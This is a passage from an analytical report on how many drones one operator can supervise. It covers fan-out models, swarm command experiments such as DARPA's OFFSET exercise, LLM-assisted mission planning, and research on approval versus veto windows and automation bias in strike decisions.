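Both fan-out formulas assume identical vehicles with independent tasks, so that one vehicle's trouble does not make another's more likely. That will often be false in war, where a jammer can disrupt the navigation of a whole swarm at once. If all six surveillance drones need 60 seconds of attention each at the same time, the operator reaches the first immediately and the last after 300 seconds, for a mean wait of 150 seconds. The average neglect time over the whole mission could still be 300 seconds, and the formula without waits would still give six drones.

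Coordination can also reduce the operator's work, since one drone may take over another's task without the operator's help. This too violates the assumption that the drones work independently.

A less obvious assumption is that neglect time depends only on the machine. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this with 12 people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots in a maze. Participants had eight minutes to collect objects before the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. For each object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for interpreting a sensor image.

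Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, and then the gains stopped. They lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Performance was best with somewhere between four and six robots.

The average interaction was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but the neglect time was much longer. Participants with few robots had time to spare and used it to correct routes that looked odd. With more robots, they left each one alone for longer and sent robots deeper into the maze. The original formula therefore gave a higher fan-out the more robots the researchers put in the test, so a trial with two robots could not be used to estimate how many a person could manage.

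The wait-time formula gave much steadier predictions, but they were below the observed four to six. Cummings and Mitchell had presented the formula as an upper limit, but people exceeded it here. The double counting of queues may partly explain this. Crandall and Cummings also tested two other published methods and concluded that none of the four could consistently predict the right number.

They then replaced the averages with a simulation, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, developed further. The researchers record a real team at work and use the recordings to build a simulated one. In each round, the program draws four things from recorded moments that resemble the current situation:

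1. how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle
2. which vehicle the operator chooses
3. what that vehicle does while it has the operator's attention
4. what it does after the operator leaves it alone

The program repeats this until the mission ends, then runs the mission thousands of times. The designer gets an estimate of how many objects a team of each size will collect and how many vehicles it will lose. This is more useful than a single fan-out number because the best team size depends on what a lost vehicle costs.

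In this study, 64 people played a version of the maze game. The gains again stopped at six vehicles, while losses rose as teams grew from two to six. The researchers built their model from the 16 participants who had no extra help, then used it to predict how the others would do with new tools. One tool suggested cities on the map and saved about five seconds per search, and every prediction for it fell within the margin of error.

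The model was less accurate for vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. Two-vehicle teams lost more vehicles than it predicted. Crandall and colleagues suspect that operators trusted the automation too much, though they call this explanation unsubstantiated. If they are right, a model built from how people behave with one machine can fail when a new machine changes that behaviour.

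The simulation still assumes that tasks are independent and that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time, so it does not cover commands to groups. Such commands would matter in a case like the field exercise reported in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, where one person supervised more than 100 robots.

### Ten drones on paper

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of fan-out. Six experienced pilots, wearing mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature city, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilots launched them after charging, took manual control after warnings of a possible collision or loss of GPS, and rerouted them to cover more of the buildings. Each session lasted seven minutes.

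Before the main study, the researchers timed these tasks with three other pilots. A launch took about 5 seconds, and each drone needed one every 526 seconds. Manual control took 38 seconds and rerouting took 51 seconds, and a drone needed each of these 0.4 times per session. On average, a drone needed 24.8 seconds of attention every 263 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6. There is no "+ 1" because the interval between requests already includes the interaction.

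The first two rows of the table show the operator's utilisation, calculated from the same timings. The other rows show what Xu and colleagues measured. They tested awareness by pausing the simulation, hiding the display and asking, for example, how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated utilisation | 47% | 94% | 141% |
| Calculated utilisation without rerouting | 23% | 46% | 69% |
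| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

A fan-out of 10.6 means the operator is busy 100 per cent of the time. At the 70 per cent threshold, the same timings allow only about seven drones, which fits the sharp drop in awareness between 5 and 10. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 the practical range. One pilot said that five drones were comfortable and that 15 were only for a simulator.

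The calculated workload with 15 drones was 141 per cent of a pilot's time, but the pilots still got through the sessions. Several did so by leaving more to the automation. One explained that with few drones he could plan routes, but with too many, "my priority is to keep everyone safe". Rerouting was optional and made up about half of the calculated work. Without it, 15 drones would have kept a pilot busy for 69 per cent of the time.

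This adaptation makes fan-out hard to measure, because people who run out of time drop whatever seems least urgent. In a building inspection, they accept a less efficient route. An operator who has to confirm targets could save just as much time by checking each one less carefully, and the swarm would still seem to run smoothly.

Output per drone fell with 15 drones, but this is weak evidence that the pilots were overloaded, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points. At the rate per drone achieved with ten, 15 drones would have needed 573. Six pilots are also too few for precise estimates, and Xu and colleagues note that they did not test military missions or long shifts.

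### Three or four aircraft, and the work around them

Tests with larger aircraft suggest that one operator can supervise fewer of them. At a conference in January 2026, researchers from NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology said that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. The operators judged the ten-vehicle display from static mock-ups, so the finding reflects their concerns about ten aircraft. A consultant quoted in Aerospace America took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic, but it does not show how operators perform with five or six.

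Later in 2026, Brinkmann reported on four days of simulations by NASA and Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi. According to Wisk, one person safely supervised three aircraft, sometimes with more than one emergency at once. NASA supplied real air traffic controllers, which makes the test more realistic than most. But the result comes from a company announcement, and Wisk would not say how many flights it had simulated.

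Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes an experiment in which certified pilots supervised four large simulated aircraft that dropped water or retardant on a wildfire, while an "air boss" gave them instructions by radio. The pilots managed all four even in complex situations. While still supervising four, they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places.

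Some researchers doubt that the number of drones is the main cause of workload. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess, in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025), modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of autonomous delivery drones over a city. In the model, fleet size had only a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands of the task seemed to matter more. This result depends on what the researchers assumed about those demands. But Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* similarly reports that communication requirements affected workload in one set of operations more than the number of aircraft did.

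These results are compatible with the logic of fan-out. A very autonomous drone has a long neglect time, so adding another creates little extra work. But the formula leaves out work that doesn't depend on the number of drones, such as radio calls and watching the airspace. An operator who could otherwise supervise six surveillance drones can supervise only four if they spend 30 per cent of their time on the radio. Military operators are likely to have a lot of such work, since they also have to report to commanders and keep track of friendly troops.

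### When the number changes during a mission

A swarm in combat will lose drones and may receive replacements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. In two studies, 34 participants in total watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying as a flock. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

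Participants tended to rate their workload higher when the number of drones had just dropped by two than when it had stayed the same from clip to clip. For example, ten drones felt harder after a clip with twelve than after a clip with ten. The effect was less clear after a drop of four. After small increases, the ratings were equal or lower. When the number changed by eight or more, the difference in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

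The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising a mission. Still, they suggest that an operator who loses two of twelve drones may not immediately find the work as easy as a formula would predict for ten. Hunt and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who considered it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

A system could monitor the operator for overload as it develops instead of setting a fixed number of drones. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that adapts fan-out to predict failures in real time, using eye movements to track the operator's attention. In the experiment, overload meant damage to simulated drones that crossed hazardous areas. Such a system could detect that an operator has not looked at a drone in trouble, even when utilisation suggests the operator has time to spare.

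## Directing a swarm as a group

An operator can get around the fan-out limit by giving orders to a group and letting software divide the work. Suppose a commander wants 30 drones to inspect six buildings. Tasking the drones individually takes 30 instructions, but giving one order per building takes six, even with 60 drones. The operator's workload then depends mainly on how many jobs there are and how often they go wrong.

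Such an order is called a tactic, a named group behaviour that the operator orders with a single command. The computer scientist Julie Adams compares the operator to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it slightly, according to Oregon State University. Much of the field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme in which engineers built large swarms of small robots for use in towns.

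### One command, step by step

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the swarm of a team led by Raytheon BBN, which mixed cheap multirotor drones with small ground robots. The commander wears a virtual-reality headset and sees a model of the town, like a general's sand table. An order to inspect the outside of a building then works as follows:

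1. The commander points a hand controller at the building and picks "Surveil" from a menu.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, looks for suitable drones near the building. It needs some with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. The dispatcher turns the tactic into instructions for each drone it has picked.
4. Each drone plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to look at it. If another vehicle blocks the way, the drone tries to solve the problem itself. If it stays stuck, the commander can order a "Nudge", which makes it climb a little and plan again.
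5. The drones send their positions and finds to the dispatcher, and symbols appear in the commander's model of the town.
6. When a drone's battery runs low, after 10 to 20 minutes, another drone takes over its part of the job. The first flies back to the launch area, where a person changes the battery.

If the tactic fails, a synthetic voice alerts the commander. The commander can also select specific drones for a job or assign it to an already labeled group. For larger operations, the team prepares a mission plan beforehand and tests it in simulation. The plan contains many tactics, some of which start only when the commander signals, so pressing one virtual button can launch dozens of vehicles.

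*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes another interface from the same programme, which leaves more of the choice to the robots. The operator draws a symbol on a map. Software matches the symbol to a tactic and replaces the drawing with an icon. The operator then fills in details such as the altitude and presses "Execute Now". A server breaks the tactic into simple actions, such as moving to a location, and the robots bid for them.

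An operator may hardly notice whether a dispatcher or an auction picked the drones. The icon matters more because it shows, before any drone moves, how the software interpreted the gesture. If the icon is wrong, the operator can delete it by scribbling over it.

### Selecting a subgroup or placing a beacon

In the sketching interface, the operator can draw a lasso around some robots so that only those robots bid for a job. Another approach is to mark a place and give the order to any robots that come near it. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (*Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2013) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 32 people, mostly students, who each used only one.

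With selection, the operator draws a rectangle around some robots and gives them a behaviour, such as heading for a point or spreading out. The same robots stay selected wherever they go. With a beacon, the operator places a circle on the map, and every robot inside it adopts the beacon's behaviour. The beacon stays until the operator removes it, so it also affects robots that arrive minutes later.

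Beacons and selection suit different jobs. An operator can guide a whole swarm through a gap between two hills by marking the gap once with a beacon, whereas with selection the operator would have to select each batch of robots as it arrived. Selection is easier when one group has to do several things in a row, because the group stays under the operator's control as it moves.

In the experiment, simulated robots searched for people who appeared at random places. The robots had to stay close to each person to collect information, which lost value while no robot was there, and pass it to a base through a chain of other robots. After 25 minutes of training, participants completed seven five-minute missions with between 50 and 200 robots. These were the averages for missions with 100:

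| | Selection | Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Score (information collected) | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions per mission | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacons changed the behaviour of far more robots with fewer instructions, but the results were worse. People who used beacons tended to score lower the more robots each instruction affected. A likely reason is that a beacon also pulls in robots that were already doing something useful.

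Kolling and colleagues also tested each method with larger swarms. They gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors and radios, so that every swarm had about the same total capability. Software that ran the swarm without a human scored about the same at every size, but people scored lower as the swarm grew. According to the researchers' trend lines, both methods would score about 690 with 50 robots. With 200, selection would score about 570 and beacons about 470.

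Participants did not give more instructions to larger swarms. Each instruction covered more robots, and Kolling and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the operator controlled each robot less precisely. In the 200-robot missions, people who used selection scored much better if they gave more instructions. So group commands keep the number of orders from growing, but a large swarm still benefits from an operator who has time to direct small parts of it.

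The participants were beginners, and beacons may take longer to learn. But when two experienced operators who had helped build the system tried it, selection still did better than beacons in six of the seven missions.

Beacons remain useful when the operator doesn't know where the robots are, because a transmitter can broadcast an order to everything within an area. A no-go zone, which operators could draw in Williamson and colleagues' interface, similarly applies to any robot that reaches it. Both stay in effect as more robots arrive, which is an advantage for a limit that should bind every drone but a risk for a one-off order, because a forgotten beacon keeps broadcasting it.

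### The final OFFSET exercise

The programme's last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The Raytheon team's robots had to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives disabled many of them. Adams and colleagues studied the two people who took turns as commander, collecting data in 12 shifts. Four of those shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because it was raining.

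Their paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!", but its count of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On 16 November, for example, it had 91 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, and one commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The headset shows both kinds the same way, so simulated vehicles fairly test how many symbols a person can handle. But they are easier to command, because they never block each other at launch or fall from the sky in high wind, as some of the real drones did.

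In the largest shift, on 18 November, the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area and added 50 simulated ones. Two commanders each took half of the team's area, and together they deployed 110 vehicles. The researchers measured one commander's workload and found that this commander was never overloaded. That commander also felt that sharing the work had made it easier. The other felt it was harder, because the two had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what happened near the boundary between their halves.

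The single commander also relied on a team. Safety spotters stood in the field, other people changed batteries, and someone else looked after the dispatcher. A team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. It is still remarkable that one person gave all the orders to the vehicles, but an army could not use these numbers to work out how many soldiers a swarm needs.

To measure workload, Adams and colleagues had the commanders wear a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone captured their speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these signals into an estimate between 0 and 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

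Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload. The paper's figure of 3.2 per cent is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.

The paper also says that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently. The percentage measures their total time above it, not the number of crossings. At five seconds each, the 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Those minutes came in many short spells across eight of the 12 shifts, the longest lasting four minutes and 15 seconds.

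The estimates showing overload also clustered in time. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. The commander launched a large volley within seconds, and vehicles began to block each other. Normally the commander would have let the vehicles resolve this on their own, but this time issued new tactics early to get the swarm moving. In those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. A low average for a whole exercise can therefore hide the periods when a commander has least attention to spare, and in combat the most important decisions might arise in those periods.

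Overload did not always come from the number of vehicles. The longest spell was on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue tactics to a system that did not work properly.

Picking vehicles by hand also strained the commanders. In some shifts, the dispatcher assigned real and simulated drones to the same job. One commander had to search the launch area for simulated drones only, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. One of the two commanders called picking single vehicles "not only tedious, but error prone", and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. When commanders can't trust the software to choose, they have to handle drones one at a time.

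The workload estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, which may be too low for someone watching many robots across a town. Stress raised the commanders' heart rate and breathing, which made their physical workload look higher than it was. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so ordinary soldiers might do worse.

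The exercise did not test judgements about killing. Civilians, enemies and bombs were printed tags, similar to QR codes, which the robots' software looked up in a table. The software didn't have to tell a civilian from a fighter at dusk, and nobody had to decide whether a man with a spade was digging a ditch or burying a mine. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or live video for checking it, could increase the commander's workload. To confirm real targets, a commander would also need much better video than the team had in earlier exercises, when poor images, limited bandwidth and frequent loss of contact with the drones made it of little use outdoors.

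### When the swarm grows or shrinks

At Fort Campbell, the number of active vehicles kept changing as robots were knocked out, flew back for batteries or rejoined the mission. Hunt and colleagues imitated this in their 2026 study with clips of coloured drones. Workload seemed to stay raised after a small loss of drones but not after a small gain. Participants' comments partly fit this pattern. One described "a bit of a relief" when the number dropped, as a rest after tracking more drones. Sudden increases surprised people slightly more than sudden decreases, and some described stress or panic.

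Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones in small steps, and perhaps use a large change to clear any leftover workload. Adding drones in small steps is sensible and easy to try. It would have meant launching the visitors' day swarm in stages, which also makes blockages less likely. Using a large change is harder to recommend, because accuracy fell after large increases.

Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring, so a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their results are therefore of little use for estimating how long it takes to reorganise a swarm that has just lost a third of its drones.

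### Planning with a language model

A menu of tactics works only if somebody has programmed a suitable tactic beforehand. Researchers are now trying to have a large language model work out the steps from a general goal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tested this in a simulated civilian rescue mission after an accident at a chemical plant, with fires, leaks and injured people.

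Language models can write plans that sound plausible but put steps in the wrong order or require something a robot can't do. The system therefore starts with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A typical rule has the form

□(event → ◇response)

which means that whenever the event occurs, the response must follow eventually. If a drone finds an injured person, for instance, a rescue must follow. Software uses these rules to work out which orders of tasks are allowed. The language model then breaks each task into steps, such as fetching water, driving to the fire and spraying. An optimisation program assigns the steps to robots, and the operator can confirm or correct the result at several points.

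In a study with 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-experts, the system cut non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds. The researchers scored the plans against experts' answers, and non-experts' scores rose from 7.9 to 9.0. Experts who used the system reached 9.8. Experts intervened 1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3 for non-experts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attributed this difference to the non-experts' unfamiliarity with the subject.

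The language model was a fast assistant, but its plans were much worse without human checks. When the researchers removed those checks, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from about 98 to 57.

Some of the paper's headline figures are less impressive in context. The abstract reports a 49 per cent reduction in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from a questionnaire about workload. Stress as measured by heart rate and skin response fell by 11 per cent. The paper also reports 77 per cent fewer interactions than with manual planning. Even so, in the main 11-minute simulation, one operator supervising 40 robots made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. In the trial with real robots, three operators supervised eight robots.

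The study is good evidence that a language model can help people plan faster, but weaker evidence that one person's workload stays low while 40 robots work. It also assumes uninterrupted communications, which an enemy with jammers would disrupt.

### Military programmes for plain-language orders

The US military wants something similar for its own drones. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into actions by machines from different manufacturers.

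Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the autonomous warfare group, told Defense One (2026) that people should be able to command drones as they already command troops, by stating the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the aim is to move beyond the usual minimum of one operator per drone.

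Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays a Pentagon announcement of 19 November, says the software will reduce operators' workload. The programme is still running, and the Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge is complete, so there is no public evidence yet of how often the software misinterprets an order.

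The obvious danger is that the software will misinterpret the order. A sergeant who knows the town would understand "Search the east side before dark and keep away from the school", but software has to convert it into a boundary for the east side, a time for dark, and a distance from the school, which could be 50 metres or 500. The operator can overlook such details when writing a sentence, whereas a tactic menu requires the operator to settle them. To reduce the risk, the software could draw its interpretation on the map, including the boundaries and times, and wait, as the sketching interface does, for the operator to press "execute".

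### What the operator stops seeing

With a group order, the operator sets the swarm's purpose and software chooses which drones go, how they get there and which ones replace them. These details usually matter only when something goes wrong, and the operator may then have trouble finding them out.

Adams and colleagues' records for 16 November show that giving orders to the group was often manageable, but working out what had happened to its members was hard. The highest workload estimate of the whole exercise came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning vehicles had finished their jobs or been knocked out. The longest overload of that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the same commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

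The interface contained much of this information. Commanders could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment, current tactic and planned route. But a commander who spent three seconds on each of 100 vehicles would need five minutes to check them all, and by then the first readings would be out of date. The display can also be wrong. One commander later said the team was "flying blind" during a network problem, when it kept launching vehicles while the positions on the screen were at least half a minute old.

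According to earlier research cited by Hunt and colleagues, operators with summary displays such as heat maps often still want access to individual drones, for example to diagnose faults. A better display might therefore alert the operator to exceptions, such as a drone that has stopped reporting or abandoned its part of a search.

The software's hidden choices also affect what an operator knows about a target, because they determine the angle and quality of the pictures the operator sees. Suppose the commander in the valley orders a search of the northern wood for rocket launchers. The software sends the three nearest drones, and one of them reports a launcher. The commander may not realise that a drone with a better camera was slightly further away, or that no drone has viewed the vehicle from the other side.

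The actions a tactic includes matter even more. In the OFFSET exercise, a robot could respond automatically when it recognised a tag, and robots with the right equipment could "neutralise" an enemy. If a real tactic included force in the same way, one order could lead to several engagements against targets no person had seen. If each engagement needs its own approval, as in the valley, the operator's attention limits how many targets the swarm can engage, however many drones it has.

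## Approving each strike or vetoing it

With a veto window, the swarm strikes unless somebody objects in time, so waiting for approval no longer limits its pace. But an inattentive operator becomes much more dangerous.

Suppose the drones in the valley have found a probable rocket launcher. The operator might see the same picture, label and map position under both arrangements, but doing nothing has opposite effects:

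| | Approval | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine shows | A proposed strike and a request for consent | A planned strike and a countdown |
| To let the strike happen | The operator approves it | The operator does nothing |
| To prevent the strike | The operator does nothing | The operator cancels it in time |
| If the operator is busy with another drone | The strike waits, and the target may escape | The strike goes ahead unreviewed |
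| Error that silence can cause | A missed target | A wrongful strike |

Suppose a swarm proposes 100 strikes, ten of them on wrong targets. The operator judges 80 correctly but is too busy to review the other 20, of which 18 are on valid targets and two are on wrong ones. If each strike needs approval, the swarm misses those 18 valid targets; if strikes go ahead unless vetoed, it hits all 18 but also the two wrong ones. The veto is better only if a wrongful strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. A crew defending itself against incoming missiles might accept that risk, since a missed target could kill them all. The risk is much harder to accept when the target is a parked vehicle that may belong to a farmer.

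A busy operator can easily run out of time to veto a strike. In the simplest queue model, the share of requests that wait longer than t is u × e^(−(1 − u)t/IT), where u is the fraction of time the operator is busy and IT is the mean interaction time. If interactions average 20 seconds, 24 per cent of requests wait more than 30 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, and 45 per cent do at 70 per cent. The model overstates the problem for a veto because expired requests leave the queue and a sensible operator would handle strike requests before others. Even so, waiting in the queue can use up much of a 30-second veto window before the operator looks at the target.

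### Wrong-target strikes in the four-drone experiment

In the four-drone experiment, the operator had 30 seconds to veto a strike at the highest level of automation. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes two boxes on the screen, one for cancelling the arming of a weapon and one for cancelling its firing. At the other three levels, no strike happened unless the operator acted, as under approval, but the computer never prompted the operator to consent to a strike it had proposed.

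Headquarters removed targets from the list twice in the calmer session and three times in the busier one. A red message and a sound announced each change, and participants had to notice the message and stop the right drone. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, counted how often a drone destroyed a removed target anyway. They call these targets "friendly" in their summary, but participants did not have to recognise friendly troops in a picture.

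The people with the veto window did best on several measures. Their drones spent the least time waiting for attention, and they best understood what was currently happening. But they destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, which had a graphical timeline and fired by hand. The group that worked from a text table and also fired by hand destroyed the most wrong targets, so the results do not show that firing by hand is safer than a veto.

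The participants destroyed eight wrong targets, one in the calmer session and seven in the busier one. They nominally had 24 chances to make this mistake in the calmer session and 36 in the busier one, so the error rates were about 4 and 19 per cent. The difference between the sessions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the differences between the levels of automation were not (p = 0.878).

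Each level had only three participants, and the seven mistakes in the busier session average fewer than two per group. A group that made no mistakes in its nine chances could still have had a true error rate of up to 28 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence standard. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people let more wrongful strikes through when plans keep changing, but it is too small to show whether a veto causes more of them than firing by hand.

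Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless suggest why both extremes did badly. The veto group had become complacent about arming and firing, which it regarded as the computer's job. Its members correctly cancelled 13 strikes but used the veto box for only five. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. The people with the text table, by contrast, were busy throughout and coped by scanning their screens in a fixed pattern, which may have become so automatic that they fired without thinking.

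The veto group's good overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted mistakes. They deducted 45 points for a wrongly destroyed target, the same number they awarded for correctly destroying an average one. Cummings and Mitchell doubt that a veto is suitable for releasing weapons, where a mistake can have severe consequences, and consider high automation more appropriate for reconnaissance. They also cite two earlier studies of people supervising up to four drones. In the first, people performed better and had better situation awareness with approval than with a veto, but in the second there was no difference.

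During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Mitchell and colleagues, crews often ran the Patriot system in modes that correspond to a veto. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

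### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: acting on a machine's wrong advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

Requiring approval protects against strikes going ahead while the operator is not looking at the screen. It helps much less when the operator looks but trusts a wrong label, because the same people are hit whether the operator clicks "approve" or lets a veto countdown run out.

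Approval can become routine even when nobody is in a hurry. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* discusses RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Its users press one button to confirm the software's assessment or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, even though only 18 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

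A check that looks careful may also miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks, and its work sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, an operator who confirms that a vehicle is inside the search area still hasn't checked whether it is a launcher.

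### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a machine's random advice. They presented the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol had marked it. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

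| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, people who had heard the robot disagree did worse than chance, even though it had told them it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference, since even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box led people to change 65.1 per cent of their identifications.

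Participants showed some care in deciding whether to change their answers. They were less willing to change from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, and those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed.

Deferring to a partner when unsure is often sensible. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot was guessing. They also had nothing to check, because the picture without its symbol contained no clue. An operator with live video can look again, and may know how the software did in tests. A commander therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often trained operators would approve a wrong strike. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the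 task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiments do show that high stakes and a warning are not enough to make people resist a machine's confident advice when their own evidence is weak.

People may be more sceptical of moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a targeting system can influence a moral decision without giving moral advice. An operator who would never let software decide whether a man deserves to die may still trust it to detect whether he is carrying a rifle.

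### The nine-country experiment and time pressure

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The evidence, such as the shape of the aircraft's tail, was usually visible. Participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds there was none.

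People with almost no background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Those who had done well in practice rounds changed their answers less often. However, these figures include people who corrected a mistake, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

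Because everyone had to hurry, the experiment can't show the effect of the time limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compared three levels of time pressure and found that people relied more on a facial recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31 per cent under low pressure and by about 45 per cent under medium and high pressure. This difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level, so it is uncertain whether haste caused the larger drop. But most people failed to correct the system's errors even under low pressure.

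Experts also sometimes accept wrong advice from an AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI. Half the slides came with a ten-second countdown. The AI generally improved their performance, but in 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice from the AI. The countdown did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

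These results give some support to proposals to set minimum decision times for strikes. More time reduces the pressure to defer, but an operator who doesn't know what to look for may take longer and still defer.

Better software can also make operators worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people failed to catch mistakes significantly more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. For example, if a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 proposals and the operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, ten get through. If an improved system is wrong in only 20, but the operator has come to trust it and catches just half, ten still get through.

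### Training

The best military evidence on training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

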